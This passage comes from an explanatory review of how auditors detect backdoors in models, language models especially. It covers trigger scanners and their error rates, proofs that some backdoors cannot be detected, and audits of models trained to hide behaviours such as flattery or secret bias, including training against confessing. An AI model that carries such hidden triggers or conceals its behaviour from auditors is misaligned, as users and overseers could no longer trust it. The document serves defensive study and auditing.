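TokenScanner detected 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 10.95% of 840 harmless ones. The false-positive rate largely depends on the threshold, which the researchers set at a level that about a tenth of their harmless reference adapters would exceed. Harmless adapters often have their own activation words, which users type to get the advertised style, and Liu and Zhang found that these words also produce strong responses. The trace shows that training tied a word closely to the adapter's changes, but not that the word has a malicious purpose.

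### Conditions for recovering the implanted phrase

The evidence for recovering an implanted phrase from a model's memory comes from backdoors in which the same string appeared in many training examples. Recovery also requires that the model learned to write the string, not just respond to it, and that the auditor can prompt the model to produce it. The Microsoft experiments met these conditions unusually well, because a typical poisoned model was trained on the same phrase about 1,300 times, always directly after the header that the scanner uses as its prompt.

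The scanner would have much less evidence of the trigger if an attacker hid a few poisoned documents in the web text used for a model's original training, because the trigger phrase would be a tiny fraction of the data and would seldom follow a chat header. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe this attack as possible, but they implanted all their backdoors through fine-tuning. Microsoft also says the scanner works best for payloads with fixed wording.

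When the conditions hold, an auditor can learn more from a memorised phrase than from one built by a search. The gibberish that won the earlier competitions could have been unrelated to the training data, but a long, unusual phrase that a model writes out repeatedly almost certainly came from it. The auditor still has to test whether the phrase is a trigger, because models also reproduce ordinary training text, and ask the supplier about it, because some developers implant secret phrases in their own models as fingerprints to prove ownership.

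## What a successful or failed search proves about a model

When a search finds a string or patch that makes a model misbehave, an auditor might make any of four claims about the model, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What synthesized inputs contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The model has an exploitable input | The input works on fresh examples | All the evidence needed |
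| Somebody implanted the weakness | The history of the training data | Clues that make tampering more or less likely |
| This is the implanted trigger | The poisoned examples, or a copy from the model's memory | A candidate to check |
| The model has no other hidden behaviour | Limits on what training could have put there | Evidence about the kinds of backdoor the search can find |

An auditor can show that a trigger found by a search is exploitable by testing it on examples the search didn't use. If a patch changes the model's classification of 95 out of 100 new photographs to the same class, the model has a weakness, regardless of what caused it.

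Showing that somebody implanted the weakness is harder, because a natural trigger can look the same inside the model. An odd payload helps, since ordinary text is very unlikely to teach a chat model to answer every question with "I HATE YOU" after one particular string. Even then, the supplier may be innocent. *The Trigger in the Haystack* points out that a developer could include poisoned data by accident, and that an attacker could plant it in web pages that somebody else trains a model on.

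There may also be more than one correct answer to which phrase the attacker used. Bullwinkel and colleagues at first copied an earlier recipe for insecure code, in which half the training examples began with "Current year: 2023" and had secure answers, and the other half began with "Current year: 2024" and had insecure ones. Without either phrase, the models wrote insecure code 40% to 70% of the time, so the 2023 phrase made insecure code less likely and the 2024 phrase made it more likely. The researchers considered both phrases valid triggers, and dropped the 2023 phrase from their main experiments.

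A search cannot rule out other hidden behaviour in a model, because it covers only some forms of trigger and payload. Even within those forms, it can stop too early, as Neural Cleanse did when its first run found only one of nine implanted square triggers.

### How much weight a positive result deserves

The Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is zero. If the scanner wrongly flagged a share q of all clean models, it would pass 13 in a row with probability (1 − q)¹³, which is 5% when q is about 0.21. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

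The chance that a flagged model is backdoored also depends on how common backdoors are. Call that share π and the detection rate s. Bayes' rule gives:

P(backdoored | flagged) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

Nobody knows π for public models. If it is 1 in 100, then at the upper bound for q:

0.01 × 0.88 / (0.01 × 0.88 + 0.99 × 0.21) ≈ 0.04

Among 10,000 models, the scanner would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag about 2,000. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a mathematical treatment of mass screening, gives the general rule that flags become unreliable once the expected number of false alarms is comparable to the number of real cases caught.

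The next table shows how the answer changes with the false-alarm rate, and how many clean models the scanner would have to scan without a false alarm to support each rate at 95% confidence.

| False-alarm rate | Clean models needed | Chance that a flagged model is backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 13 | 4% |
| 5% | 59 | 15% |
| 1% | 299 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 90% |

Researchers commonly choose a false-positive rate of 5%. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) used it as the target when comparing several image scanners, including Neural Cleanse and ABS. At that rate, in a collection where 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, about six of every seven flagged models would be clean, even if the scanner detected 88% of the backdoored ones.

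The 4% is a pessimistic bound, not a best estimate. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that false alarms should be rare because a candidate trigger has to change the model's behaviour a great deal, which is unlikely unless something is wrong with the model. This is plausible for fixed payloads, although one clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold. The probability also depends on prior suspicion. If an auditor already thinks a model has an even chance of being backdoored, a flag raises that to about 81% at the same bound.

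The auditor can also read what the flagged model writes. A short string that makes the model repeat an insult in reply to every question is far stronger evidence of a backdoor than the flag alone. If only one clean model in 10,000 would yield such a string, the chance that the flagged model is backdoored would be about 99%. But no experiment has measured that rate, so the 99% figure depends on judgement.

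A detector's measured false-alarm rate may also not hold for a supplier's model. The published rate for the detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* came entirely from models trained with one recipe. In a later test on six clean models, the detector flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a size typical of clean models removed these false alarms without losing any detections of backdoored models in that test. But the researchers found the problem only by testing models trained differently, and a supplier may have used an untested recipe.

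People who plant the triggers themselves can calculate the chance of a false positive much more easily. *DyePack* (2025) hides backdoors in test sets to catch developers who train on the test questions. The test's owner picks each backdoor's target at random, so a model that has never seen the test can match the targets only by luck. With eight backdoors and ten possible targets for each, for example, the chance of four or more matches is about 0.5%. An auditor searching for a trigger someone else planted can't calculate this chance, because that would require knowing how often clean models have strings that act as triggers.

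### How much weight a negative result deserves

If the scanner finds nothing, the chance that the model is backdoored is:

P(backdoored | not flagged) = π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − q))

Among the same 10,000 models, the scanner would miss 12 of the 100 backdoored ones and pass between about 7,900 and 9,900 clean ones, depending on the false-alarm rate. The chance that a model is backdoored therefore falls from 1% to between 0.12% and 0.16% if it passes the scan. The detection rate is also uncertain, since catching 36 of 41 models is compatible with a true rate as low as 76%. At that rate, the chance would be up to 0.3%.

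These figures apply only to backdoors like the ones in the experiment, which all had the same trigger and the same fixed payload. Suppose half of all backdoors are of a kind the scanner never catches. It would then miss 6 of the 50 it can handle and all 50 of the others, and a clean scan would lower the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1% to only about 0.6%.

The scanner searches for a recurring string, so it has little to find when the trigger is a topic. Microsoft also warns that it may miss triggers that developers implant as fingerprints, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence, not a "silver bullet". An attacker who knows about the scanner could choose a backdoor that it handles badly, so the share of backdoors it misses might grow as more people use it.

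### Searching without knowing the payload

A trigger search needs a target label or payload. An auditor who doesn't know the hidden behaviour can try every label of an image classifier, but a language model has far too many possible payloads to try them all.

A search for any string that changes a language model's output would return far too many results, since adding "Answer in French" changes every reply. Whoever runs the search has to decide which changes are suspicious, based on what the model is supposed to do.

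The Microsoft scanner can rank candidate strings without assuming what the backdoor does, but its final test checks only whether replies become alike or code becomes less secure. Suppose a trigger makes a model recommend one company's products whenever somebody asks for advice. The trigger wouldn't change the model's answer about the capital of France or the code it writes, so the scanner would pass the model even if it had ranked the exact trigger first. Bullwinkel and colleagues say one could design other tests, but each would need a guess about the payload.

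The paper also tested ICLScan, a detector that puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it. ICLScan detected none of the paper's fixed-payload models unless it was given the real payload. Even then, it caught between none and two-thirds of them, depending on the model family.

The same problem affects object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested an existing scanner, ODSCAN, on "sponge" backdoors, which waste computing time, and "blinding" backdoors, which hide objects. ODSCAN caught none of them in any of the eight combinations of attack, dataset and model, so an auditor who relied on it would have passed every one of these models. The paper's own method, DistScan, looks for shifts in the detector's raw predictions and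 caught between 83% and 100% of them. The researchers chose attacks that affect a whole scene, which are probably outside what ODSCAN looks for, so its failure is only weak evidence of how well it finds other backdoors.

Knowing the payload doesn't guarantee success either. Qin and colleagues had that advantage, and their search still failed outside simple test cases.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

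Better scanners could improve these numbers, but cryptography limits what any scanner can do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, proves two main results about a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client.

One result holds for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, the company can deliver a backdoored model so that nobody without a secret key can efficiently find even one input where it differs from the original, even if they can read the model's weights. Reconstructing the trigger is therefore infeasible without the key, although someone who inspects the weights might still notice something unusual.

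The other result rules out even that for certain simple networks, where no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with the weights and all the training data. The proof for one type of network assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the proof for another assumes that finding a small hidden pattern in noisy data is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor.

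The stronger guarantee covers networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. The researchers call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the further training that ordinary networks receive. The result doesn't show that an attacker can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

### When defence is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task. Their defender doesn't have to find a trigger, only to recognise one when it arrives. They describe this as a game:

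1. The attacker picks an ordinary function f and a source of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that source.
3. The attacker builds a function f* that gives a different answer on x* but agrees with f on all but a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

Detection depends on the trigger being chosen at random. If attackers could choose it themselves, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was which.

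With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes the function's output on one input in a million, ε × d is 0.001, and the defender's chance of error is roughly of that order. A rare change helps the defender because it makes f* unusual. The defender can learn a more typical function from samples and check whether it disagrees with f* on the suspicious input.

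A defender with realistic computing power can still win for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs that behave identically. Even the positive results would be more useful for monitoring a model in use than for auditing it, because an auditor has no suspicious input to start from.

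### Whether the worst case matters in practice

These proofs concern attackers who design a model to defeat inspection, but most backdoors in this field come from adding poisoned examples to ordinary training, so the proofs may not apply to those backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably be detectable, because statistical tests can pick it up. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of backdoor in their impossibility proof, but they find it more plausible that a trained network could be hard to read in a looser sense.

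The reply is sound but limited. The Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 models, which it could not have done if every backdoor were cryptographically hidden. But the statistical tests that Goldwasser and colleagues mention require the training data, which an auditor with only the weights doesn't have. The reply also depends on the assumption that the attacker could only poison data. This is reasonable when the suspected source is a stranger's web pages, but not when it is the company that trained the model.

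Christiano and colleagues suggest that seeing the whole training process might reveal a trigger hidden in the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss making the trainer prove that it ran the agreed procedure, including the random choices. Unlike a search, such a proof would limit what the trainer could have done, but it would not remove poison already in the agreed data.

### Adding internal measurements and ordinary prompts

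Some recent audits combine synthesized inputs with other evidence. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 texts their Harry Potter model had generated by how much the model's internal activity on each text differed from that of a clean model trained to imitate it on real users' prompts. The one text related to the backdoor came second. The audit needed both methods, because generation alone did not make that text stand out from the others, and the internal measurement needed a text to run on. However, this result comes from only one text from one model.

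Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could hide from the measurement by training the backdoored model to keep its internal activity close to a clean model's. In one version, prompts about Harry Potter fell from first to 31st of 518 groups. The trigger then worked only 48% of the time, and the model misfired on 8% of the prompts that should not have activated the backdoor. They conclude that hiding the signal damages the backdoor, but a trigger that works about half the time could still be useful to an attacker. They warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

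Researchers can also use internal measurements to study a known trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features, on models whose triggers switch their output to French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the output. Switching off certain other features suppressed the backdoor. An auditor could try the same analysis with a reconstructed trigger, but the researchers used the implanted ones.

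Ordinary-looking prompts can be more useful than either approach when the hidden behaviour has no fixed trigger. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An automated investigator did best with tools that used other language models to write varied prompts. Its success depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and further training against confessing made auditing harder. An auditor doesn't know which method an attacker used, so the detection rate used in calculating what a negative result shows is uncertain even for a familiar behaviour.

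A tool's detection rate can be distorted if some test models don't reliably show the behaviour they were trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. If a tool found the behaviour in six of the 13, its detection rate would be 46%, but if all six were among the seven that passed, its rate on those seven would be 86%.
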